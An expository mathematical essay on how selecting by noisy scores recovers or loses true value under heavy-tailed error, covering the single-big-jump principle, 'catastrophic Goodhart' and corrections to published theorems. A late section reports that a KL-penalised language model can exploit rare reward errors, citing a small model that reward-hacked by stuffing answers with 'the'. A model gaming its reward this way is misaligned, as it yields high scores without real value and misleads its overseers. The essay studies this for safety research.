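Under exponential noise, making an error one unit larger always divides its probability by the same factor. Under heavy-tailed noise, that factor usually falls towards 1 as errors grow, so an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99. If true value also has a heavy tail, a very high score almost always combines an exceptionally good proposal with an ordinary reviewer error, or an ordinary proposal with an exceptionally large error.

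This is the principle of a single big jump, which Foss and colleagues use to characterise subexponential distributions. For true value and noise, which may have different distributions, it takes the form

$$\Pr(V+X>t)\sim\Pr(V>t)+\Pr(X>t),$$

where $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. A lemma in *The principle of a single big jump* gives this result whenever both tail functions are approximately constant multiples of the same subexponential tail. One of the constants can be zero, which covers the case where one tail is negligible next to the other.

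### A proof for power laws

Suppose that the two tail functions fall like $c_V t^{-\alpha_V}$ and $c_X t^{-\alpha_X}$, and that neither $V$ nor $X$ can be negative. If either component exceeds $t$, so does the sum. Therefore

$$\Pr(V+X>t)\ge\Pr(V>t)+\Pr(X>t)-\Pr(V>t)\Pr(X>t).$$

For a bound in the other direction, pick a small number $\delta$. If the sum exceeds $t$, then either one component exceeds $(1-\delta)t$ or both exceed $\delta t$, so

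$$\Pr(V+X>t)\le\Pr(V>(1-\delta)t)+\Pr(X>(1-\delta)t)+\Pr(V>\delta t)\Pr(X>\delta t).$$

Lowering the level from $t$ to $(1-\delta)t$ multiplies a power-law tail by about $(1-\delta)^{-\alpha}$, which is close to 1 when $\delta$ is small. The last term falls like $t^{-(\alpha_V+\alpha_X)}$, faster than either tail, so it becomes negligible as $t$ grows. The ratio of the two bounds therefore approaches 1 as $t$ goes to infinity and then $\delta$ goes to 0.

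The argument fails for normal variables, because a small change in a high level changes the tail probability by a large factor. Lowering the level by 1% multiplies the tail probability by about 2.7 at $t=10$ and by about $10^{43}$ at $t=100$.

The power-law approximation is rough at moderate scores. If value and noise both have the Pareto tail $t^{-2}$, the chance of a score above 10 is 0.030, while the approximation gives 0.020. The error falls to 4% at 100 and 0.4% at 1,000.

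### Why an even split is unlikely

Suppose that value and noise both have densities proportional to $\exp(-\sqrt{x})$ for positive $x$, and that they sum to 100. A value of 100 with no noise lowers the joint log density by $\sqrt{100}=10$ from its peak. A value of 50 with a noise of 50 lowers it by $2\sqrt{50}=14.1$, so the even split is about 63 times less likely. With normal densities, the even split is instead the most likely.

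On a diagram with value on the horizontal axis and luck on the vertical axis, all items with a score of 100 lie on the straight line between $(100,0)$ and $(0,100)$. For two standard normal variables, the curves of equal density are circles around the origin, and the smallest circle that reaches the line touches it at its midpoint. For the density $\exp(-\sqrt{x})$, the curves bend towards the origin. The curve from $(100,0)$ to $(0,100)$ passes through $(25,25)$, so it meets the line only at the two ends.

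Tails of this shape can arise when factors multiply. If a proposal's value is the number of people it reaches times the benefit to each, and both factors are independent and exponential with mean 1, the value exceeds $x$ whenever both factors exceed $\sqrt{x}$. The value therefore exceeds $x$ with probability at least $e^{-2\sqrt{x}}$. Foss and colleagues use the same argument to show that the product of three normal variables is heavy-tailed, even though each factor is light-tailed.

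Any one even split is unlikely, but a score can split unevenly in many ways without one component making up all of it. The smaller component exceeds a tenth of the score in about 36% of cases when the score is 100, but in only about 0.4% when the score is 1,000.

Lehtomaa (2015), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, studies the share of one component when two independent copies of a variable add up to a given total. If the log density is eventually convex, as it is for $\exp(-\sqrt{x})$, the lognormal and power laws, the share tends to 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it is eventually concave, as for the normal, the share tends to one half. (Lehtomaa's theorem also requires the density of the share to vanish between these points, which it does in all these examples.)

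A light-tailed distribution can also produce a large sum through one large component. Lehtomaa's example is a density proportional to $\exp(-x-\sqrt{x})$. When two independent draws, $v$ and $t-v$, add up to $t$, the factors $e^{-v}$ and $e^{-(t-v)}$ multiply to $e^{-t}$ for every split, so the total is split exactly as it would be under $\exp(-\sqrt{x})$, with one large component. A density proportional to $\exp(-x+\sqrt{x})$ has a heavier tail but produces even splits. Unlike in the heavy-tailed case, the smaller component under $\exp(-x-\sqrt{x})$ does not keep its population average, which is below 1, but averages about 6 when the total is very large.

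### Catastrophes and conspiracies

Nair and colleagues call the two patterns the catastrophe principle and the conspiracy principle. In a catastrophe, a sum is about as likely to exceed a high level as its largest term is. In a conspiracy, the sum is far more likely to exceed the level than its largest term is, because it usually takes several terms together to get there. If value and noise are both standard normal, only about one in 10,000 proposals that score 6 or more has a value or an error above 6. If both instead have the Pareto tail $t^{-2}$, 96% of proposals that score 100 or more have a value or an error above 100.

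Cunningham gives everyday examples of these principles. A year with very many earthquake deaths probably had one huge earthquake, and a random group with a high average number of Twitter followers probably includes one celebrity. But a random group with a high average height probably consists of tall people.

From this Cunningham argues that extreme events typically have one main cause, while the economist Scott Sumner holds that they generally have several. One of their examples is Bob Beamon's 1968 long jump, which broke the world record by a wide margin. Critics pointed to Mexico City's thin air, a fast runway and the strongest tailwind the rules allow. His rivals, including the joint holders of the previous record, jumped in the same conditions and did not come close. The size of the gap suggests a heavy tail, and so one large cause, but a single jump is weak evidence about the shape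 of a distribution. Sumner's account would be right if many light-tailed influences had combined.

Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009), in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations of their Sum*, consider two independent copies of a subexponential variable whose sum exceeds $t$. In the limit of large $t$, the smaller copy keeps its ordinary distribution, and the larger behaves like a single copy that exceeds $t$ by itself. Each copy is equally likely to be the larger. *Quantitative bounds for large deviations of heavy tailed random variables* (2022) contrasts this with sums of many light-tailed terms. In those sums, a high total changes the distribution of every term through exponential tilting, the same reweighting that produces the plateau under exponential noise.

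A sum of many heavy-tailed terms can show both patterns at different levels. Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, start from a result of Nagaev for $n$ independent terms with mean zero, standard deviation $\sigma$ and a power-law tail with exponent $\beta>2$. Under a mild extra condition, the chance that the sum exceeds a high level $x$ is approximately

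$$\Pr\!\left(Z>\frac{x}{\sigma\sqrt n}\right)+n\Pr(\text{one term}>x),$$

where $Z$ is standard normal. The first part describes many terms that are all slightly high, and the second describes one big jump. The second takes over near $x=\sigma\sqrt{(\beta-2)\,n\ln n}$. With 100 terms and an exponent of 4, this is about three standard deviations of the sum.

### Partial recovery is a lottery

Suppose now that value and noise have power-law tails with the same exponent $\alpha>1$, but with different weights $c_V$ and $c_X$. By the single-big-jump principle, the chance that value supplies the jump approaches

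$$p=\frac{c_V}{c_V+c_X}.$$

If value supplies it, nearly all of the score is real. Otherwise, the proposal has an ordinary value, which is negligible next to the score. The expected true value therefore approaches a share $p$ of the score. For threshold selection, the average score above a cut-off $t$ is about $t\,\alpha/(\alpha-1)$, so

$$E[V\mid U\ge t]\approx p\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,t.$$

Selection recovers value without limit, but only part of each extra point is real. In this respect the result looks like the normal case.

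The share depends differently on the size of the errors, though. If noise has the same distribution as value but is $k$ times as wide, it exceeds $t$ as often as value exceeds $t/k$, so $c_X=k^\alpha c_V$ and

$$p=\frac{1}{1+k^\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=3$ and noise twice as wide, the share is one ninth. Value still accounts for one fifth of the score's variance, as in the normal case. An analyst who shrinks scores by the variance ratio would therefore overestimate the value of the top proposals by a factor of almost two. Halving the errors would raise the share to one half.

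Outcomes also vary widely around the average. Suppose value has the Pareto tail $t^{-3}$ from 1 upwards, with a population average of 1.5, and noise is twice as wide. A proposal that scores exactly 100 has an expected value of 12.7, but hardly any such proposals are worth close to that. About 88% are ordinary, with an average value of 1.5, and the other 12% are worth 97 on average. A foundation that funds nine proposals with this score should expect roughly one enormous success and eight ordinary results.

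The standard deviation of true value grows in proportion to the score, unlike in the normal case. At a score of 100, it is about 31.

### Why a second score helps so much

When true values at a given score fall into two widely separated groups, even a crude second measurement can distinguish them. Suppose an independent second reviewer rates the proposals that scored 100. A proposal worth 97 will probably score about 100 again, while one worth 1.5 will probably get a single-digit score, because a second huge error is as rare as the first.

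A proposal scores at least $t$ from both reviewers because of exceptional value with probability about $c_V t^{-\alpha}$, and because of two exceptional errors with probability only about $c_X^2 t^{-2\alpha}$. In the example, with a cut-off of 100, errors explain both scores for fewer than one in 10,000 of the proposals that pass both reviews. The foundation needs second reviews only for the few proposals that did well in the first round, so the cost is small.

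If the foundation averages the two scores, a single error has to exceed $2t$ to add more than $t$ to the average, and either reviewer can make such an error. So the noise weight falls from $c_X$ to $2^{1-\alpha}c_X$, and the share in the example rises from one ninth to one third. If the foundation uses the lower score, both errors have to be large to raise it much, which squares the noise's tail function and doubles its exponent. Noise then has a lighter tail than value, so nearly all of a very high score comes from value. For normal variables, the average is the best summary of two equally precise scores, and using it raises the share from one fifth to one third.

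If reviewers also make huge downward errors, using the lower score lets one such error hide an excellent proposal. The median of three scores protects against errors in both directions, since at least two scores must have large errors in the same direction to move it far. Neither method works if the errors have a common cause. For example, fabricated data that misled the first reviewer will probably mislead the second.

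### Other heavy tails do not share a fixed proportion

Widening the noise multiplies its tail by the same factor at every level only when the noise follows a power law. For most other heavy tails, the factor grows with the level, so a fixed difference in width matters more as selection gets stricter. The next table gives the odds that noise rather than value exceeds a level by itself, when noise has the same distribution as value but twice as wide.

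| Tail of value | Odds at 100 | Odds at 10,000 | Expected value of survivors as the cut-off rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, $\alpha=3$ | 8 to 1 | 8 to 1 | grows in proportion to the cut-off |
| Lognormal | 22 to 1 | 500 to 1 | grows like $t^{0.31}$ |
| Weibull, $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$ | 19 to 1 | $5\times10^{12}$ to 1 | returns to the population average |

For the Weibull, the odds are $\exp(\sqrt{t}-\sqrt{t/2})$, or about $\exp(0.29\sqrt{t})$. They grow faster than any power of $t$, so noise's share of the score approaches 1 as $t$ increases. The same happens if the noise is only 1% wider than the value, but only at a much higher cut-off. If the two widths are equal, value and noise each account for half of the score on average.

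In the lognormal row, the chance that value supplied the jump falls like $t^{-0.69}$, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. When value does supply it, the proposal is worth about $t$, so the expected value grows like $t^{0.31}$. It rises without limit, while its share of the score shrinks to zero. If the noise were more than $e$ (about 2.7) times as wide, the chance would fall faster than $t$ grows, and the expected value would return to the average.

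Selecting on the lower of two scores also reverses the result for the Weibull. Squaring the noise tail $e^{-\sqrt{t/2}}$ gives $e^{-\sqrt{2t}}$, which is the tail of noise half as wide as value. In the limit, value then accounts for all of a high score.

### Power laws with different exponents

The same contest between a falling chance and a growing prize decides what happens when value and noise have power-law tails with different exponents. Let $g=\alpha_V-\alpha_X$ be the gap between them, so that a positive gap means that the noise has the heavier tail. Let $w$ be the chance that value supplied the jump. If $\alpha_V$ is above 1, so that value has a finite average, then for a high cut-off

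$$E[V\mid U\ge t]\approx w\,\frac{\alpha_V}{\alpha_V-1}\,t+(1-w)\,E[V].$$

When the gap $g$ is positive, $w$ is about $(c_V/c_X)\,t^{-g}$, so the first term behaves like $t^{1-g}$. It grows if $g$ is below 1, stays constant if $g$ is 1, and shrinks to zero if $g$ is above 1.

The next table shows the expected value of the survivors when value and noise both have Pareto distributions starting at 1. Value has the tail $t^{-3}$ and a population average of 1.5, and noise has the tail exponent shown.

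| Noise exponent | Gap | Cut-off 100 | Cut-off 1,000 | Cut-off 10,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 147 | 1,497 | 14,997 | full recovery |
| 3 | 0 | 74.6 | 750 | 7,500 | half of the score |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 14.9 | 47.4 | 150 | grows like $\sqrt{t}$ |
| 2 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | plateau at 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.55 | 1.52 | reversion to 1.5 |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive the same growth rates but leave out gaps of exactly 0 and 1. The last row is a case of the general reversion theorem. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* states the theorem with the condition that the ratio of the noise's tail to value's tail grows faster than $t$. For power laws, this means a gap above 1.

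In the first row, value accounts for almost all of a high score, but expected luck levels off at 2.67, twice its population average, as the score rises. This follows from swapping value and noise in the formula. If the gap were between −1 and 0, expected luck would grow without limit, though more slowly than the score.

The plateau at a gap of 1 is

$$E[V]+\frac{\alpha_V}{\alpha_V-1}\cdot\frac{c_V}{c_X},$$

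and it differs from the plateau under exponential noise in how value is distributed among the survivors. Under exponential noise, selection makes moderately good proposals more common, and every reasonably large group of survivors benefits. Here, almost all survivors are ordinary. At a cut-off of 100, about one in a hundred is an exceptional proposal worth 150 on average, which is enough to double the expected value from 1.5 to 3. At a cut-off of 10,000, only about one in ten thousand is exceptional, but those are worth 15,000 on average. A foundation that funds twenty proposals at either cut-off will most likely see no benefit from its selection at all.

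### The sign of the correlation

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's fifth theorem concerns the correlation between score and true value among the selected when value and noise both have power-law tails with finite variance. They write the density exponents as $\gamma$ for value and $\beta$ for noise. Each is one higher than the tail function's exponent, so $\gamma-\beta$ is the same gap $g$. According to the theorem, the correlation tends to 1 if the gap is negative. For any gap between 0 and 2, it is supposed to approach zero from below, in proportion to $-C$ for a positive constant $C$.

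The constant is not always positive. Simplifying the published formula gives

$$C=(\gamma-\beta-1)\,\frac{\gamma-1}{(\gamma-2)(\gamma-3)}\sqrt{\frac{(\gamma-3)(\beta-3)}{(\gamma-1)(\beta-1)}}.$$

All factors except the first are positive, so $C$ has the same sign as $g-1$. With $\gamma=5$ and $\beta=4.5$, a gap of 0.5, $C$ is about −0.154 and the correlation is positive. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume that $\gamma$ exceeds $\beta+1$ when they prove that $C$ is positive, so their proof covers only gaps above 1.

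The sign of the correlation depends on how the expected value changes with the score. Among the selected, the covariance between $V$ and $U$ equals the covariance between $E[V\mid U]$ and $U$, because deviations from the expected value at each score average out. If the gap $g$ is between 0 and 1, the expected value at a score of $s$ grows like $s^{1-g}$, so those with higher scores are better on average and the correlation is positive. If the gap is above 1, the expected value falls back towards the average as the score rises, so the correlation is negative.

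When the gap is exactly 0, the correlation settles at a positive level. For $\alpha=3$, it is 0.45 when value and noise are equally wide and 0.17 when noise is twice as wide.

For gaps above 2, the theorem gives the correct sign but the wrong magnitude. An item of ordinary value $v$ that passes a high cut-off $t$ scores $t+(t-v)/(\beta-2)$ on average, so the covariance between value and score among the selected items tends to $-\mathrm{Var}(V)/(\beta-2)$. The theorem's second constant, $D$, should therefore be $1/(\beta-2)$. For the exponents that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, $\gamma=7$ and $\beta=3.5$, the published value of $D$ is about three times too large.

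With the correction, both the correlation and the growth of the expected value favour stricter selection for gaps between 0 and 1, although value makes up a shrinking share of each high score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead classify these gaps as a strong Goodhart's law, in which further selection on the score harms the goal.

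## Noise with a much heavier tail than value: the expected value returns to the average

When value and noise both follow power laws and the noise's exponent is smaller by more than 1, very strict selection ends up with ordinary proposals. Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which doesn't require power laws. Suppose that $V$ has a finite average, that $X$ is subexponential and independent of $V$, and that for some $p>1$

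$$\frac{t^p\,\Pr(V>t)}{\Pr(X>t)}\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

Then

$$E[V\mid U\ge t]\to E[V].$$

The theorem covers any value with a normal or exponential tail when the noise is lognormal or follows a power law. It also covers noise with the tail $e^{-x^a}$, where $a < 1$, when the tail of value falls like $e^{-v^c}$ with $c > a$, however close the two exponents are.

### What the conditions rule out

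Without a finite average for $V$, there would be nothing for the expected value to return to.

A subexponential tail is long-tailed, so at a high cut-off a proposal worth 2 has almost the same chance of passing as one worth 0. A heavy tail alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the noise equals $2^k$ with probability $2^{-k}$ for $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, and half of all proposals are worth 0 and half are worth 2. At a cut-off just above $2^k$, a good proposal needs an error of at least $2^k$ to pass, but a worthless one needs at least $2^{k+1}$, which is half as likely. The expected value of the survivors is then 1.33. At cut-offs between $2^k + 2$ and $2^{k+1}$, both kinds need the same error, so the expected value is 1, the average of all proposals. As the cut-off rises, the expected value keeps alternating between 1.33 and 1.

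If $V$ has an upper bound, long-tailed noise is enough for the expected value to return to the average. If $V$ is unbounded, the result also depends on the other half of the subexponential property, which makes it negligibly likely that a high score combines a fairly large value with a fairly large error.

The last condition compares the tails. It isn't enough for value to have the lighter one, because the rare proposals with an exceptional value are worth at least $t$ each. They add roughly

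$$t\cdot\frac{\Pr(V>t)}{\Pr(X>t)}$$

to the survivors' expected value, so the ratio of the tails has to shrink faster than $t$ grows. This is why power laws with exponents of 3 and 2.5 gave an expected value that grew like $\sqrt t$.

For power-law noise, $p=1$ would work as well as $p>1$, but for even heavier noise the condition needs $p>1$. Suppose that $\Pr(X>t)=1/\ln t$ and $\Pr(V>t)=1/(t(\ln t)^2)$ for $t$ above $e$, and that the rest of the proposals are worth 0. The average of $V$ is 2. The ratio of the tails times $t$ is $1/\ln t$, which goes to zero, so the condition holds with $p=1$. But the survivors' expected value goes to 3, because the exceptional proposals are often worth far more than $t$, and the contribution of that excess to the average of $V$ shrinks only as fast as the noise's tail.

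A condition that takes this into account is

$$\frac{1}{\Pr(X>t)}\int_t^\infty v\,f_V(v)\,dv\to 0.$$

The integral is what proposals worth more than $t$ contribute to the population average. If the noise is subexponential and $V$ has a finite average, the expected value returns to $E[V]$ exactly when this condition holds. Kwa and colleagues' condition implies this one and is easier to check.

### The proof, in four ranges of value

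Divide the top and bottom of the threshold formula by $\Pr(X\ge t)$. The weight on each value $v$ becomes

$$Q_t(v)=\frac{\Pr(X\ge t-v)}{\Pr(X\ge t)},$$

which is 1 at $v=0$ and never decreases as $v$ rises. If all the weights were 1, the formula would give the population average. Because the noise is long-tailed, the weight on any fixed $v$ approaches 1 as the cut-off rises. However, at every cut-off there are some values so large that their weights are enormous, and the proof has to show that they are too rare to matter.

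Kwa and colleagues separate the two kinds of value with a function $h(t)$. It grows without limit, so that eventually almost every proposal has a value between $-h(t)$ and $h(t)$. But it grows slowly enough that

$$\frac{\Pr(X\ge t-h(t))}{\Pr(X\ge t)}\to 1,$$

so within that range selection barely changes the distribution of value.

Every long-tailed noise allows such a function. One choice of $h$ equals 1 until the cut-off is so high that shifting it by 2 changes the tail probability by less than 1%, then equals 2 until a shift of 3 changes it by less than half a percent, and so on. For noise with a power-law tail, $h(t)=\sqrt t$ grows slowly enough. For the tail $e^{-\sqrt t}$ it grows slightly too fast, because lowering the cut-off by $\sqrt t$ multiplies the tail probability by a factor that tends to 1.65 rather than 1, but $h(t)=t^{1/3}$ works. For exponential noise no choice works,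 since even a shift of 1 changes the tail probability by a fixed factor.

**Values below $-h(t)$.** The weights here lie between 0 and 1, so selection can remove at most what these proposals contribute to the population average. That contribution shrinks to zero as $h(t)$ grows, because $V$ has a finite average.

Values between $-h(t)$ and $h(t)$ all have weights close to 1, so they contribute almost the same amount as they do in the population, which is nearly all of $E[V]$.

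**Values between $h(t)$ and $t-h(t)$.** A proposal in this range passes only if its error exceeds $h(t)$, so its value and its error both exceed $h(t)$. Because the noise is subexponential, the chance that two independent copies of it both exceed $h(t)$ and sum to more than $t$ is negligible next to $\Pr(X>t)$. Large values are rarer than large errors, so a large value combined with a large error is even less likely than two large errors.

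To turn this into a bound on the expected value, each proposal has to count in proportion to its value. The published proof replaces every $v$ in the range by $t$. That overstates the values just above $h(t)$ so much that, if $h$ grows slowly, the bound can grow instead of vanishing. The theorem survives, because a small change repairs the step. Let $W$ be a variable with density proportional to $v\,f_V(v)$ for positive $v$. The tail condition on $V$ ensures that $\Pr(W>t)/\Pr(X>t)$ also goes to zero. The range's contribution is then at most a constant times

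$$\Pr(W+X>t,\ W>h(t),\ X>h(t)),$$

and a lemma from the textbook by Foss and colleagues, which Kwa and colleagues already use, shows that this is negligible next to $\Pr(X>t)$.

**Values above $t-h(t)$.** These proposals can pass with little or no luck. No weight can exceed $1/\Pr(X\ge t)$, so with $s=t-h(t)$ the contribution is at most

$$\frac{1}{\Pr(X\ge t)}\int_s^\infty v f_V(v)\,dv=\frac{1}{\Pr(X\ge t)}\left(s\Pr(V>s)+\int_s^\infty\Pr(V>v)\,dv\right).$$

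Because of how $h$ was chosen, replacing $\Pr(X\ge t)$ with $\Pr(X\ge s)$ makes no difference in the limit. The tail condition then makes both terms go to zero. The second term requires $p>1$, because the integral of $v^{-p}$ up to infinity is finite only in that case.

The numerator of the formula therefore tends to $E[V]$. The same argument, without the factor $v$, shows that the denominator tends to 1.

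The table shows how much each range contributes to the survivors' expected value when value has the Pareto tail $t^{-3}$, noise has the Pareto tail $t^{-1.5}$, and $h(t)=\sqrt t$. The population average is 1.5, and no proposal is worth less than 1, so the lowest range is empty.

| True value | Cut-off 100 | Cut-off 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $h(t)$ | 1.491 | 1.500 |
| Between $h(t)$ and $t-h(t)$ | 0.021 | 0.0002 |
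| Above $t-h(t)$ | 0.154 | 0.015 |
| Expected value of survivors | 1.666 | 1.515 |

At a cut-off of 100, nearly all of the gain from selection comes from about one survivor in a thousand, worth 150 on average.

### How the gain fades

If $V$ is bounded or light-tailed, exceptional proposals play no part in the limit, and the gain has a simple approximation. At a high cut-off the weight on value $v$ is about $1+r(t)\,v$, where $r$ is the hazard rate of the noise. Putting this into the formula gives

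$$E[V\mid U\ge t]-E[V]\approx r(t)\,\mathrm{Var}(V).$$

For power-law noise with exponent $\alpha$, the hazard rate is $\alpha/t$, so doubling the cut-off $t$ halves the gain. Each doubling takes about $\alpha$ more bits of selection.

A very accurate score can select almost perfectly before this happens. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot a case where value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the noise has a power-law tail with exponent 2.5. If the standard deviation of the noise is 1/256 that of value, keeping one proposal in 800 gives an expected value of 0.999. Keeping one in 3 million gives 0.88, one in 150 million gives 0.64, and one in 18 billion gives 0.52.

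El-Mhamdi and Hoang also tried lognormal noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, which they could not analyse theoretically. In their numerical results, the expected value rises, falls, and then rises again to a new high. They warn that the computation may be unreliable, and the hazard rate suggests that it is. For this noise, the hazard rate increases up to an error of about 2.4, then decreases towards zero. The expected value must therefore rise until the cut-off reaches 2.4 and fall towards the average of 0.5 from 3.4 onwards. Any dip and second rise would have to fit between those two cut-offs.

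Kwa and colleagues ran a simulation in which they chose the top scorer among up to 65,536 candidates, repeating each choice 100 times. Value was either normal or Student's $t$ with 10 degrees of freedom, and had twice the standard deviation of the noise. With normal noise, the winner's true value kept rising as they added candidates. They also paired each kind of value with lognormal noise and with Student's $t$ noise with 3 and 5 degrees of freedom. In five of these six pairings, the winner's true value began to fall at around 100 to 1,000 candidates. In the sixth, where value had 10 degrees of freedom and noise had 5, the winner's true value peaked only near the largest number tested. With noise from the Lévy distribution, whose tail exponent is one half, selection never noticeably raised the winner's true value.

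The theorem does not cover one of the five declines, the one where value has a Student's $t$ distribution and noise is lognormal. Value has the heavier tail there, because a lognormal tail eventually falls faster than any power law, so the expected value must at some point start rising again. For a standard lognormal, rescaled to half the standard deviation of value, the rise begins only when fewer than one candidate in $10^{34}$ survives, so the simulation does not show it.

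### When value has the much heavier tail

The theorem makes no distinction between value and noise except in its conditions, so the two can trade places. If $V$ is subexponential, $X$ has a finite average, and the tail of $X$ is lighter by more than a factor of $t^p$ for some $p>1$, then

$$E[X\mid U\ge t]\to E[X].$$

When value has the much heavier tail instead, proposals that pass a strict cut-off are, on average, almost no luckier than the population. Swapping the two distributions in the table gives value the tail $t^{-1.5}$ and noise the tail $t^{-3}$. Proposals that score 100 or more then score about 297 on average, of which 1.67 points are luck, compared with an average of 1.5 points across all proposals. The foundation can take such scores almost at face value, even though its reviewers' errors are heavy-tailed.

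### Rewarding high scores without a cut-off

Developers of language models usually train a model to earn a high score and penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour, rather than apply a strict cut-off. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities. A model that stays close to its starting point may still be able to exploit rare errors in the score.

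Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope fails if the original scores are heavy-tailed. Their construction leaves the original behaviour almost unchanged but makes outputs that score above $t$ slightly more common. Suppose that scores have the Pareto tail $t^{-2}$ and that the new model produces such outputs with probability $5/t$. These outputs score $2t$ on average, so they raise the overall average by about 10, whatever $t$ is. The divergence is only about 0.04 when $t$ is 1,000, and 0.00007 when $t$ is a million. The penalty can therefore be made arbitrarily small while the average score rises by a fixed amount. Replacing 5 with a larger constant can make that amount as large as desired.

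If true value is light-tailed, a small divergence also keeps expected true value close to where it started. The model then gets a much higher score with almost no gain in true value. Training may not find such a model, though. As Kwa and colleagues point out, it is one of many that score well, and the result depends on how training proceeds.

They also trained a small language model on a reward with an added heavy-tailed error based on how many times "the" appeared. Halfway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it filled its answers with the word, and its reward passed a billion. Capping the reward would have prevented this, but a cap creates its own errors when the true value is also heavy-tailed. For example, a trading program whose reward stops growing beyond some profit gets no extra reward for very large gains.

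### Is a return to the average a catastrophe?

Reversion is a safeguard in estimation. If a proposal scores 10,000 and most others score about 2, it is sensible to conclude that something went wrong with the rating. De Finetti and Dawid studied reversion as a way to discount such outliers, and *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013) credits Anthony O'Hagan with generalising Dawid's conditions in 1979. Andrade and Omey (2012), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, use the same class of tails as Kwa and colleagues. Statisticians still build models to have this property. Pia and Vanhatalo (2026), in *On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models*, design one for count data that ignores absurd inputs as well as absurd outcomes.

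Kwa and colleagues call the same behaviour "catastrophic Goodhart". When they first presented the theorem online, one reader objected that "catastrophic" suggests an outcome far worse than average, whereas the theorem describes a return to the average. The reader worried that an AI company might even take the theorem as reassuring proof that optimising too hard does no harm in the worst case.

The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing its ability to do one task after training on another. Such a model performs the first task about as badly as an untrained one. Another part of the reply was that the starting point may not be harmless. If the unselected population consists of the outputs of a language model before any alignment training, reversion means the training has achieved nothing. For a system powerful enough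 to reshape the world, a typical outcome could be a disaster.

The objection is mathematically right, since the theorem doesn't specify how good the average is, but in practice that is what matters. If the expected value of the selected proposals returns to the average, a foundation whose average applicant does some good will waste its reviewers' time but still make useful grants. If the average proposal does harm, the foundation would do better to fund nothing. In both cases the foundation would have found better proposals with a looser cut-off, so its results may fall far short of what selection could have achieved.

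The guarantee against ending below the average requires the error to be independent of value. For example, suppose true value has the density $e^{-|v|}/2$, reviewers rate good proposals exactly, and a proposal of negative value $v$ receives an error of $v^2-v$ or $-(v^2-v)$ with equal probability. The errors average zero at every level of value, but a proposal worth −10 has an even chance of scoring 100. Proposals worth 100 are far rarer, so the expected value of those that score 100 or more is −11, and it keeps falling as the cut-off rises. In the construction by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, where worse proposals have heavier-tailed errors, $-V$ is exponential with mean 1, and the tail exponent of the error at value $v$ is $3+1/(1-v)$, which falls towards 3 for the worst proposals. The expected value falls without limit as the cut-off $t$ rises, but very slowly, roughly like $-\sqrt{\ln t}$. At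 a cut-off a million times the size of a typical error, the most common true value among the selected proposals is only about −2.7. Dependence can also prevent recovery when all the errors are light-tailed. In the earlier example, where normal noise affects only proposals worth between −1 and 1, the expected value is only 0.96 at a cut-off of 100.

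## Mostly normal noise with rare large errors: expected value rises and then falls

A higher score can mean a lower expected value even when the noise has no heavy tail. A mix of two normal distributions, one narrow and one wide, is enough. Suppose true value is standard normal and 99 reviews in 100 have a standard normal error. The remaining review is faulty, perhaps because the reviewer misread a budget or mixed up two proposals, and its error is normal with a standard deviation of 10.

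If the foundation knew which reviews were faulty, it could apply the normal formula to each group. A score of $t$ from an ordinary review implies an expected value of $t/2$. In faulty reviews, value accounts for only 1/101 of the score's variance, so the same score implies an expected value of $t/101$. Since the foundation can't tell the reviews apart, it has to average the two figures:

$$E[V\mid U=t]=w(t)\,\frac{t}{2}+\big(1-w(t)\big)\,\frac{t}{101}.$$

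Here $w(t)$ is the probability that a review with score $t$ is ordinary. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

$$\frac{w(t)}{1-w(t)}=99\cdot\sqrt{\frac{101}{2}}\cdot\exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{4}+\frac{t^2}{202}\right).$$

The 99 is the odds before seeing the score. The square root, about 7, appears because faulty scores are spread seven times as widely, so fewer of them land close to the average. The exponential factor shrinks quickly as the score rises, because ordinary reviews almost never produce very high scores.

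| Score | Chance that the review is ordinary | Expected value | Expected value if no reviews were faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 98.7% | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 93% | 1.87 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 61% | 1.53 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 9% | 0.34 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 0.01% | 0.08 | 4.00 |
| 20 | practically 0 | 0.20 | 10.00 |

The expected value peaks at 1.90, at a score of about 4.3, and is close to zero by a score of 7. A score of 6 is more than four standard deviations above average for an ordinary review, but less than one for a faulty review. Ordinary reviews that produce a 6 are even rarer than faulty reviews.

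Between these extremes, the foundation can't tell whether the review contains normal noise or a large error. At a score of 5, the proposal is either very good (worth about 2.5) or ordinary (worth about 0). The standard deviation of its true value is 1.46, compared with 1 before the review, so the foundation is less certain of the proposal's value after reading the review than it was before. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) describes a similar "grey zone" for data points that may or may not be outliers and so keep some influence on the result.

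Above a score of about 7.5, the expected value rises again because the noise still has a normal tail, so the recovery theorem for light-tailed noise applies. But each extra point of score adds only 0.01 to the expected value, so it would not return to its earlier peak until a score of about 192, which fewer than one proposal in $10^{80}$ reaches.

If the faulty reviews have heavy-tailed errors, the expected value has no lasting second rise. With Cauchy errors ten times as wide as the standard Cauchy, the expected value is 0.10 at a score of 10 and 0.02 at a score of 100, and it keeps falling towards zero as the score increases.

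The correlation between score and value in the whole population does not show whether expected value falls at high scores. In the example with normal faulty errors, the correlation is 0.58, the same as if all errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1.41. With that single normal error distribution, a score of 6 would imply an expected value of 2.0 instead of 0.34.

### Raising the cut-off too far

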